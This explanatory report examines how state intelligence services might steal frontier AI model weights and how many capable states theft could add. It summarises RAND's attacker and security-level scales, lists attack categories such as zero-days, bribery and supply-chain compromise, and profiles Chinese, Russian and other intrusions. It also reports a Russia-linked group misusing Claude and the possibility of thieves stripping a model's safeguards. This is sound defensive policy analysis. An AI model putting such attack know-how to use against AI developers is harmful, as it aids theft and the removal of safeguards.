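# Theft of frontier AI model weights by state intelligence services, and how many capable states it could add

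## What a stolen model gives a state

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine what it can do. Producing them takes months and a great deal of money. But the finished weights are an ordinary computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge. In 2026 members of both parties in the US Congress asked AI companies how they guard these files against foreign governments, especially China's. Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Theft would also change how many governments hold them, because a state that could never have trained a frontier model might still manage to steal one.

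### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading models are neural networks, in which information passes through layers of simple processing units. The units are joined by connections of varying strength, and each connection's strength is called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights by training the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next one. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), compiled for Congress, counts weights as one kind of parameter, the general word for all of a model's learned numbers. Writers on theft usually say "weights" to mean all the parameters, since a thief needs all of them.

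Running the finished model is called inference. When someone asks for a travel plan, for example, the model uses its weights to compute an itinerary, and the weights don't change. Training and inference both run on accelerators, specialised chips that perform many calculations at once. The most common are the GPU, which began as a graphics chip, and the TPU, which Google developed for AI work. The first and largest phase of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. Answering one question uses a small group of them briefly, but answering the questions of a whole intelligence service takes far more computing. Recent "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, also need more computing per answer than earlier models.

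*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the most computing-intensive training runs grew about 2.4-fold each year from 2016, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI, a research institute, attributed 47 to 67 per cent of development cost to hardware, 29 to 49 per cent to research staff and the small remainder to energy, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Growth since then looks somewhat slower. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023. That is about a doubling each year, and it puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

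These figures leave out most of the spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that stealing a model saves a thief much more than the cost of the final training run.

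Copying a model is cheap by comparison. Our World in Data gives the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, as about 700 gigabytes, or four bytes per parameter. Frontier models are larger, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, put them in the terabytes in its 2024 study of how to secure them. A few terabytes fit on a single home disk drive. The owner also keeps the original, so no missing file reveals the theft.

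### Why RAND concentrates on the weights

A laboratory has other secrets that a rival would like, such as source code, training data, the model's architecture (its structure, fixed before training) and algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how its researchers use to make better models). Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote the RAND study after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The study also provides five-level scales for grading attackers and defences. Nevo and his co-authors chose to focus on the weights for two reasons.

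A model's weights embody everything that is hard about building it. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years of computing, at a reported cost of $78 million, and a dataset rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. The weights also reflect the researchers' improvements to the training process. Reproducing the weights would require all of these, but a state that has stolen them needs only the architecture and the computing for inference. RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. It estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. That price assumes the chips are already in place and busy, so it is a poor guide to what a state needs before it starts. A state that wants to run the model in secret must first control the chips.

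RAND's other reason for focusing on weights is that they are easier to protect than architectures or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many people in a laboratory need to know it. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, so the laboratory never had exclusive control of them. The weights are a large file, and most people who use them need only the model's outputs, so a company can put the file behind an interface that returns those outputs and makes the file hard to copy.

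This second reason concerns where a defender's effort does the most good, and doesn't show that weights are worth more to every thief than other secrets. A stolen weights file contains the result of a laboratory's methods but doesn't explain them, and a state with strong laboratories of its own might prefer to have the methods. Epoch AI draws a similar lesson from its OpenAI figures: if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns what works can reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. A state without such laboratories could make little immediate use of the methods, so the weights are its obvious target.

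### What possession adds to access

Any government can already use most frontier models as a customer, but the developer sees its requests and can refuse them or close the account. A government that runs stolen weights in its own data centre avoids these controls. Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models and would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that restrain a developer. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, many safeguards are in the weights, so whoever holds the weights can remove them. An intelligence service could then use the model for tasks that the developer would block, such as attacks on foreign networks, without the developer seeing its requests.

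The developer cannot undo the loss. RAND cited press reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, but treated only one as a clear example of a developer permanently losing control of a leading model. Both were leaks to the public, and no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

A stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft, while the laboratory keeps improving its own. This matters a good deal in deciding which states count as newly capable after a theft.

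### Who counts as a capable actor

A state counts as a capable actor here if it can run a model near the current frontier, under its own control and at useful scale, for military or intelligence purposes. How close a model must be to count as "near" the frontier is open to interpretation. The definition excludes governments that only rent access from a foreign company and those that can run only one copy for a few analysts.

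Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that observers generally put China's frontier AI about seven months behind America's. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, up to about a year behind the best closed ones. Both figures are rough, and whether theft would add a capable actor depends on how much lag the definition of "capable" allows.

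| "Near the frontier" means | China, about 7 months behind | A state with no strong laboratory, using open-weight models up to a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| within 18 months | already counts; theft brings parity | already counts, if it has the chips |
| within 9 months | already counts; theft brings parity | theft could add it |
| within 3 months | theft could add it | theft could add it |

Both lags are approximate and date from early 2026. The gap between the two columns may be narrower than it looks, because Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) already describes their performance as near-frontier, though it attributes much of the progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Still, under the middle definition, a theft by China would change the balance between two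 powers without adding a capable state, while the same theft by a state with chips but no laboratory would add one.

A state can also drop out again as the frontier moves. Suppose that a model counts as "near" the frontier if it is at most *L* months behind, and that a service needs *d* months from the time a model reaches the frontier to steal it and get it working. The state then counts as a capable actor for roughly *L − d* months, unless it steals again or can improve the model itself. If *L* is nine months and *d* is six, one theft makes the state a capable actor for three months. If *d* is ten, the state doesn't qualify at all, even if the theft succeeds. The number of states that theft adds therefore depends on the date of the count.

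A fixed threshold would avoid this expiry, but the number of states above it would probably rise with or without theft, which would obscure the effect of theft. Epoch AI projected a similar rise in the number of AI models. The first notable model it found above 10²⁶ training operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. On current trends, it expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with far fewer at higher thresholds.

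### The worry in Congress

Theft lets a state have a powerful AI model without paying to develop it. Few states can pay for that development, and Epoch AI expected rising costs to shut out all but the best-funded organisations. A forecast of how many states will hold powerful AI based on budgets and chip factories will be too low if many intelligence services can steal models, but may be nearly right if only one or two can.

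In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, warned the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI that Chinese theft of their model weights could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. He wrote that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and that never before had a country's security and economic prospects depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. He asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their security measures. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of Alexandra Alper's Reuters report, describes the letters.

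Republicans had asked similar questions in April, when Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage and how the companies handle insider threats (Senate Judiciary Committee). One of their nine questions, quoted in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), was how many Chinese nationals have direct or indirect privileged access to the weights. The same month, at a hearing where Khanna questioned witnesses, Mahmood said that the United States was in no position to protect its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them (Democrats of the House Select Committee on the CCP).

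These documents are weak evidence, because the letters are requests for information and Mahmood was giving his opinion. They also don't address the number of capable states. Khanna fears losing a lead to China. *AI Security Priorities* likewise warns that theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage, which is hard to reconcile with China being seven months behind and much easier to believe of a country that has no frontier laboratory. As reported, none of the letters includes a question about which countries other than China could join the list.

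### Five steps from intention to capability

For a theft to add a capable actor, five things have to happen in order.

1. The state decides to try.
2. Its service gets into the systems of a company that holds a frontier model.
3. It copies the file out.
4. It runs the model, at useful scale and under its own control.
5. The result exceeds what the state could have had without theft, by enough to carry it over the threshold.

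China might pass the first four steps but fail step 5, which would remove it from the count. A state with no laboratory of its own could also fail step 5 if open-weight models already serve it nearly as well as a stolen model would.

Write *p* for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, within some stated period. The expected number of added states is then a sum over all the states *i* that do not already qualify:

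$$E = \sum_i p_i(\text{tries}) \times p_i(\text{gets in}) \times p_i(\text{copies out}) \times p_i(\text{runs it}) \times p_i(\text{crosses threshold})$$

When success depends on five steps, small doubts about each one greatly reduce the chance of overall success. For illustration, if every step had a probability of 0.8, the chain would succeed about one time in three, and at 0.5 for every step, about one time in thirty. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so an analyst who is slightly too pessimistic about each step will badly underestimate the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

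A looser definition of "near" shortens the list of states that theft could add, because more states already qualify. It also gives intelligence services more targets, because more companies then hold a model worth stealing and a service needs to get into only one of them.

The expected number also doesn't show how successful thefts cluster. If one company leaves a weakness open, several services may find it in the same year, so the likely outcomes may be no new capable states or several at once. The formula also leaves out states that get a stolen model from someone else. *AI Security Priorities* raises the possibility that a thief strips out a model's safeguards and redistributes it, and a government could then get a copy from an ally or buy one without having to break in and copy the weights itself.

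## How RAND grades attackers and defences

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, May 2024) grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. The levels correspond, so a system at SL3 can likely withstand an OC3 attack. The scales can therefore help estimate how many states could steal weights. If the companies that hold frontier models have reached only SL3, any state able to mount an OC4 operation is a potential thief. If they have reached SL4, most OC4 operations should fail, and the potential thieves are reduced to the few states that can do more. The scales rest on expert opinion, however, and turning a grade into a probability of theft requires further assumptions.

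### Five grades of attacker

Each grade describes an operation, so the same intelligence service can fall under several grades, depending on how much it wants the target. RAND lists the people, time and money for the operation and, separately, the tools and access the attacker already has. The figures are approximate upper limits.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker already has | Typical cases |
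|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited security expertise | several days | $1,000 | nothing | hobbyists; hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | one broadly capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | personal hacking tools and servers | professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | $1 million | major attack infrastructure, or (for the insider) access to sensitive systems | criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
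| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and interception of communications | leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | state infrastructure and access built up over decades | the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

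OC4 allows $100,000 per person for the year, which would leave little after salaries in a rich country. A state service can work within that budget because it has already paid for its tools and reuses them. RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack greatly overstates what one more operation costs such a service. Conversely, a government that has built none of this infrastructure could not mount an OC5 operation just by setting aside a billion dollars.

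OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a senior researcher who decides to steal a model. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already works inside the systems the syndicate is trying to enter. RAND put the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Each grade also includes everything the lower grades can do, so an intelligence service at OC4 can use an insider too.

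OC4 and OC5 differ partly in how much priority a government gives the target. According to Nevo and colleagues, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations are at the OC5 level. A laboratory well protected against routine espionage may become vulnerable just because a foreign government decides its weights are worth more than most other secrets.

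### Thirty-eight methods of attack

Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors, methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sort them into nine categories. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, they included it if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts said that such attacks had happened without becoming public.

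RAND then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each of the five grades of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, for more than 80 per cent. The table gives one example from each category, with the scores for the three strongest grades of attacker.

| Category (number of methods) | Example | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
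| Running unauthorised code (4) | finding and using a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know of | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | tricking an employee into giving up access | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | using a flaw in the software that decides who may enter | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | finding another, less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
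| AI-specific attacks (5) | using a flaw in machine-learning software | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | reaching a network with an air gap, meaning no connection to the outside | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | getting past the entry controls of a building | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | tampering with outside code that the company builds into its own | 4 | 5 | 5 |
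| Human intelligence (5) | bribing an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |

OC5 operations score 5 on 20 of the 38 methods, OC4 operations on nine and OC3 operations on two. OC1 and OC2 operations never score 5.

Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company at SL1, which has the protection that ordinary commercial products provide. For methods aimed at a particular defence, such as breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if several more attacks are needed. The score also takes the attacker's willingness into account, so a low score for an armed break-in may reflect reluctance as well as difficulty. Each score describes the attacker in the grade who is best at that method.

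A 5 therefore doesn't mean that an intelligence service would get the model more than 80% of the time. Most thefts would need several methods in a row, and defences better than SL1 would make each method less likely to work. But a service that fails with one method can try another, so defending well against most methods does a company little good if one remains easy.

Eight methods score 1 for every grade up to OC3 and higher for OC4 and OC5. They are

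- placing a spy as a job candidate,
- putting pressure on the organisation as a whole,
- getting past physical entry controls,
- breaking into protected hardware,
- armed break-in,
- reading secrets from a machine's emissions and other side effects,
- reconstructing a model through its public interface, and
- planting a deliberate weakness in the products or algorithms that control access.

A ninth method, military takeover, scores above 1 only at OC5. RAND uses these methods to argue that a company well defended against criminals may still have overlooked what states can do. Only some involve hacking, which suggests that a company cannot rely on its software engineers alone to keep an intelligence service out.

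RAND calls a method with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", but such a method can still have up to a one-in-five chance of working. If ten groups each had an independent 10 per cent chance of making it work, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent. RAND doesn't give this calculation, but it notes that where many attempts are likely, the overall chance of a success is higher than the score indicates.

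### Five levels of protection

Nevo and colleagues define each security level by the attacker it should stop. They give each level a benchmark, a set of measures they estimate to be the minimum for that level. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | What it should withstand | Some of the measures that mark the step |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateur attempts (OC1) | login with more than a password; access controls and logs; commercial security products |
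| SL2 | most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices; a central system for encryption keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
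| SL4 | most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during use; integrity tests for employees; four independent layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving users; supervision of everyone who enters; mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed; eight independent layers |

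The company has to meet the level wherever the weights are. RAND considers five settings: training, research on the trained model, use within the company, service to the public, and copies that run on another organisation's premises.

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of established good practice, applied without gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a service that can recruit an employee can get around it. From SL3 onwards, the defender assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access or knowledge, and tries to leave as few routes to the weights as possible. At SL4, the defender stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points and builds the protection into specialised hardware. SL5 requires equipment that did not exist in 2024, and RAND wrote then that no one could achieve SL5.

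RAND's wording also becomes more cautious at higher security levels. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. The definition of SL5 therefore does not guarantee that a system is safe from every state.

Nevo and colleagues initially placed each measure in the lowest security level whose matching attackers had a feasibility score above 1 for the method it counters. A measure against planted job candidates, for example, would first appear at SL4. They then revised the lists in several rounds with the experts, so the scores alone don't determine the final benchmarks.

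An attacker with a stock of zero-days can expect to defeat any one layer of security, so the defender needs others that the same flaw doesn't open. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer and that the layers fail independently. Two layers would let the attacker through one time in four, four layers one time in 16, and eight layers one time in 256. Independence is hard to achieve because one administrator may control several layers, or the same software may run in all of them, and eight layers protect no better than one if the same mistake can open them all.

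Layers of security also protect only the routes they cover. RAND gives the example of a system with comprehensive security, except that a thief can take a less secure copy of the weights stored elsewhere. Similarly, heavy investment against hacking does not make up for gaps in physical security or in defences against bribery. A company that has installed nine-tenths of the SL4 measures could still lose its weights to an OC3 attacker through the missing tenth, and outsiders would have trouble spotting the weakness from a list of its precautions.

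### Who gave the grades, and where they disagreed

RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 from frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers first asked them for scores, then asked them to correct provisional results, and finally held in-person workshops where experts debated the scores. They rejected any claim that a method was infeasible for a grade of attacker if they knew that attackers of that grade had used it.

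The published scores are a rough average. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and Nevo and colleagues describe the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. Some of the 190 scores may therefore reflect the views of only a few people.

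The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting it to require slightly more and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to secure a system against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

Estimates of how many states could steal a model depend heavily on this dispute. If SL3 stops everyone, the number falls close to zero once every company with a frontier model reaches it. If nothing hinders OC5, the few most capable states could still steal a model however much the companies spend, and better security could stop only the others. RAND's benchmarks are a compromise between these two views, but that isn't evidence that the benchmarks are correct.

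Experts also disagreed about two measures meant to stop the weights being copied. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND describes a heated debate over upload limits, which cap how much data may leave the servers that hold the weights. Supporters thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while opponents thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

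The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking, and their opinions varied widely on physical intrusion, supply chains and human spying. Views differed especially on reading secrets from a machine's emissions and on having many zero-days available. For every kind of method, they agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for state attackers, the ones that matter for counting capable states. The experts mostly agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

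The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders are a serious danger. They also agreed that modern, well-run infrastructure is important because it helps a security team monitor its systems and apply other measures more effectively. They thought confidential computing would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. They found it easier to agree on which measures to include than on which contribute most to security. A company that has implemented only half of a benchmark's measures most needs to know which ones matter most, and it can't learn that from RAND's scale.

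Nevo and colleagues think their scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts told them that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A study of known attacks would therefore underestimate the strongest attackers. The lack of public evidence is a good reason to take the experts seriously, but it also makes their claims hard to check. A reader can't tell whether the expert who thinks nothing stops OC5 is remembering cases or guessing from general experience.

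RAND describes the scores as estimates of feasibility at the time of writing. It marks seven of the 38 methods as liable to change very rapidly, including all five AI-specific ones and tricking employees.

### From a level to a probability

Forecasters cannot use RAND's study to calculate how often an OC4 operation succeeds against a company at SL3, because nobody counted attempts and successes. The study does contain hundreds of real cases in which attackers used the 38 methods successfully, which shows that the methods work.

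A security level can also mean either that a company would withstand a certain grade of attacker or that it has put the benchmark measures in place. RAND says only that the benchmarks roughly achieve the levels, and describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company might truthfully report that it has carried out the SL3 list and still have its weights stolen by a criminal group. The definitions also don't put a number on "likely" or set a period over which the system must resist attack.

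In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) added the numbers missing from RAND's definition. A laboratory has weights security level 4 (WSL4) if it has a 95 per cent chance of defending itself against an OC4 attempt to steal frontier model weights in under two months. He defined the other four levels the same way and set separate levels for algorithmic secrets. Unlike RAND's definition, his specifies the target, the attacker, the time allowed and the required chance of a successful defence, so people who disagree about a laboratory's level are at least disagreeing about the same event.

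Dean keeps RAND's description of OC4 as a year-long operation, so the two-month limit makes sense only as the time for the theft itself, after any preparation. He connects the limit to the speed at which data must leave the laboratory, which is higher for larger models. A laboratory could therefore pass the test with an intruder already inside if it slowed the copying enough. It could also move up a level without improving its security, because its next model was larger.

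Dean's 95 per cent threshold is stricter than RAND's "likely". A system that repels 80 per cent of OC3 attacks would fit the ordinary meaning of SL3 but fail Dean's test. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later study of how to protect laboratories' methods, uses "WSL" for the original RAND levels, without Dean's numbers. A statement that a laboratory has reached WSL3 can therefore mean different things in that study and in Dean's publication.

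Even with Dean's numbers, direct testing is practical only at the bottom of the scale. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most one attack in twenty succeeds, a company would have to withstand 59 attacks in a row by hired testers. At RAND's maximum budgets, this would cost about $59,000 for OC1, $59 million for OC3, $590 million for OC4 and $59 billion for OC5, where 1,000 experts would work for years on each attempt. Nobody will run the tests for the upper levels, so claims about those levels will continue to rest on judgement, as do Dean's own forecasts, several of which he based partly on anonymous polls of professionals at AI security workshops.

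A level also doesn't give the probability that a laboratory below it will repel an attack. Two laboratories that miss WSL4 could both be rated WSL3 even if one would repel nine in ten OC4 attempts and the other only one in ten. That difference would greatly change an estimate of how many states could steal a model.

Dean's 95 per cent applies to one attempt, so repeated attempts raise the chance that a theft succeeds. If a single service tried every two months for a year, and each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 26 per cent. If ten services each tried once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops a service in January will probably stop it again in March, and this lowers both figures. The number of attempts is also uncertain. RAND says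 the top nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but Dean restates this capacity as the number carried out worldwide. Neither statement shows how many would be aimed at an AI company.

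## Which intelligence services could carry out the theft

On public evidence, the United States, China and Russia are at OC5, the top of RAND's scale. Britain and Israel may be there too, and about a dozen states in all can probably mount an OC4 operation. These counts are judgements based on known intrusions, official assessments and two published rankings of cyber power, because governments do not disclose how capable their intelligence services are.

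A known intrusion shows the minimum a service can do. Hiding in a well-run network for a year takes patience and skill, and a service that has done it may be capable of much more. Even a service that got in with a guessed password may have far better tools that it had no reason to use.

### China

The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment (March 2026) calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, company and infrastructure networks. It also judges that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030, so China has both the means and a motive to steal model weights.

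The 2026 US threat assessment doesn't name China's two best-known campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary from a British research institute, calls this a significant omission, and The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the document understates cyber risks in general. An earlier edition covered both campaigns, according to the news site MeriTalk, and their absence from this one is not evidence that China has stopped them.

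The Volt Typhoon hackers broke into the networks of American infrastructure operators. US agencies reported in February 2024 that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. It mostly used administration tools already present in each network, which gave security software little to detect. The hackers seemed to be preparing for sabotage in a crisis, so although the campaign is good evidence of their patience, it is only weak evidence that they are skilled at moving large files.

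The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into at least nine American telecoms companies, took call records and reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. An intelligence service with access to a phone company can watch people at its other targets, including engineers at an AI company. But in August 2025, American and allied agencies reported that the hackers had got in through published flaws the carriers hadn't fixed. The agencies had seen no use of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Salt Typhoon had the scale of a large state's operation, but it didn't need the exceptional tools that RAND associates with OC5.

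A 2023 theft more closely resembles the theft of weights. Chinese hackers obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign its customers' logins, and used it to forge logins to the email of more than 20 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. A US government review board found in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how they had got the key. AI companies run their models largely on big cloud providers' machines, so a weakness at a provider could expose a company that had secured its own systems well. Together with Volt Typhoon's five years of access, this case is the best public evidence for putting China at OC5.

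Much Chinese state hacking is less sophisticated. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a private hacking company, and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. They alleged that i-Soon billed the Chinese government between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Those are OC2 and OC3 budgets. Contractors let China run many more operations, but a ministry's funding doesn't by itself raise an operation to OC4.

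RAND reports that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Wray had said that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to one even if all of those staff worked on China, and 175,000 is that ratio multiplied by a staff of 3,500. The total also depends on who counts as a hacker. It matters little for China's grade, because more than 100 OC4 operations a year, at 100 people each for a year, would occupy about 10,000 people. China could therefore be a leading cyber power with a small fraction of 175,000 hackers.

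The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* repeats an FBI estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. This matches the upper end of a private US commission's 2017 range, which covered counterfeit goods and pirated software as well as trade secrets. The estimate doesn't show how often Chinese spies succeed against a defended company.

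### Russia

The SolarWinds operation is the best public example of a patient attack through a supplier. By September 2019, officers of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had got into SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells software for managing networks. From March 2020 the company unknowingly sent its customers an update containing hidden code. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then chose about 100 companies and nine federal agencies to break into further, and in some cases forged logins to the victims' cloud email. Nobody noticed until December 2020, when a security company found the intruders in its own network.

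An AI company also builds its systems from other firms' software, and a service with this skill could enter through any of those firms. The hackers left most of the 18,000 alone, which reduced the risk of discovery. A service trying to steal one valuable file would need the same restraint.

The SVR also got into Microsoft in November 2023, by much simpler means. It tried common passwords until one opened an old test account that had no second login check, then used that account's permissions to read the email of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion in January 2024 and said in March that the hackers had used what they found to reach some of its source code. Copying terabytes off a guarded server is much harder than reading email, but one of the world's largest cloud providers had overlooked an account with access to its executives' mail.

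Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a newer campaign, whose operators used Claude. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western intelligence agencies attribute to the SVR (Martin, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, 2026). The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers, where it could offer them malicious software. It also took email from at least eight organisations by tricking users into approving a login to their cloud accounts. In all it extracted hundreds of gigabytes, somewhat less than the size of a frontier model's weights.

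Anthropic could monitor the group's work and cut off its access, which gives Russia a practical reason to want a frontier model on its own machines.

### Other states

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, assessed the cyber capabilities of 15 countries in 2021 and put only the United States in its top tier. The second tier was Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom, and the third included India, Iran, North Korea and Vietnam. Harvard's Belfer Center ranked 30 countries by cyber power in 2022. Its top ten were the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Netherlands, South Korea, Vietnam, France and Iran.

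North Korea does better in practice than its IISS tier suggests. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls its cyber programme sophisticated and agile and estimates that the country's financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, enough to fund dozens of OC4 operations. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after breaking into a supplier of the software it used to approve transfers. North Korea belongs at OC4 because it stole something valuable from a defended company through its supply chain. It is less clear whether the regime would use such a team to steal model weights, since its hackers concentrate on money and on secrets for its weapons.

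Iran is near the border between OC3 and OC4. The U.S. Intelligence Community notes that Iran's cyber successes have come against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents, such as Albania, and that it struggled to answer Israeli cyber attacks during the 12-day war of 2025. In March 2026 a group linked to Iran claimed to have extracted 50 terabytes from an American medical technology company. That would be many times the size of a frontier model, but the hackers are the only public source for the figure, and a medical company's ordinary files are easier to reach than guarded weights.

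Israel and Britain have shown more ability than Iran or North Korea. Reporters and researchers widely attribute Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges at a plant with no internet connection, to the United States and Israel together. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that Britain's signals intelligence agency had broken into Belgium's main telecoms company through its engineers' computers. France has a smaller public record, and the IISS ranks it in the second tier. India's known operations mostly concern Pakistan and China, and none of the public cases comes close to SolarWinds.

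### How many reach OC4 and OC5

Six states appear in both the top two tiers of the IISS ranking and the Belfer Center's top ten, and 12 appear in at least one. Adding North Korea and India, which are in neither group, makes 14. A reasonable estimate for OC4 is therefore about 12 to 14 states, though the number could be as low as eight or as high as perhaps 20. For OC5, the estimate is three to five. Both counts include the United States, which has most of the frontier laboratories and little reason to steal from them.

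| State | Highest grade it plausibly reaches | Main public evidence | Reason to steal American weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | OC5 | Microsoft key, Volt Typhoon | strong, though it has good models of its own |
| Russia | OC5 | SolarWinds | strong; it has no frontier laboratory |
| Israel | OC4, perhaps OC5 | Stuxnet | moderate; a close ally with its own priorities |
| United Kingdom | OC4, perhaps OC5 | Belgian telecoms intrusion | weak while it has access as an ally |
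| France | OC4 | IISS second tier | weak to moderate |
| North Korea | OC4 | Bybit theft | moderate; it mostly seeks money |
| India | OC3 to OC4 | IISS third tier | moderate |
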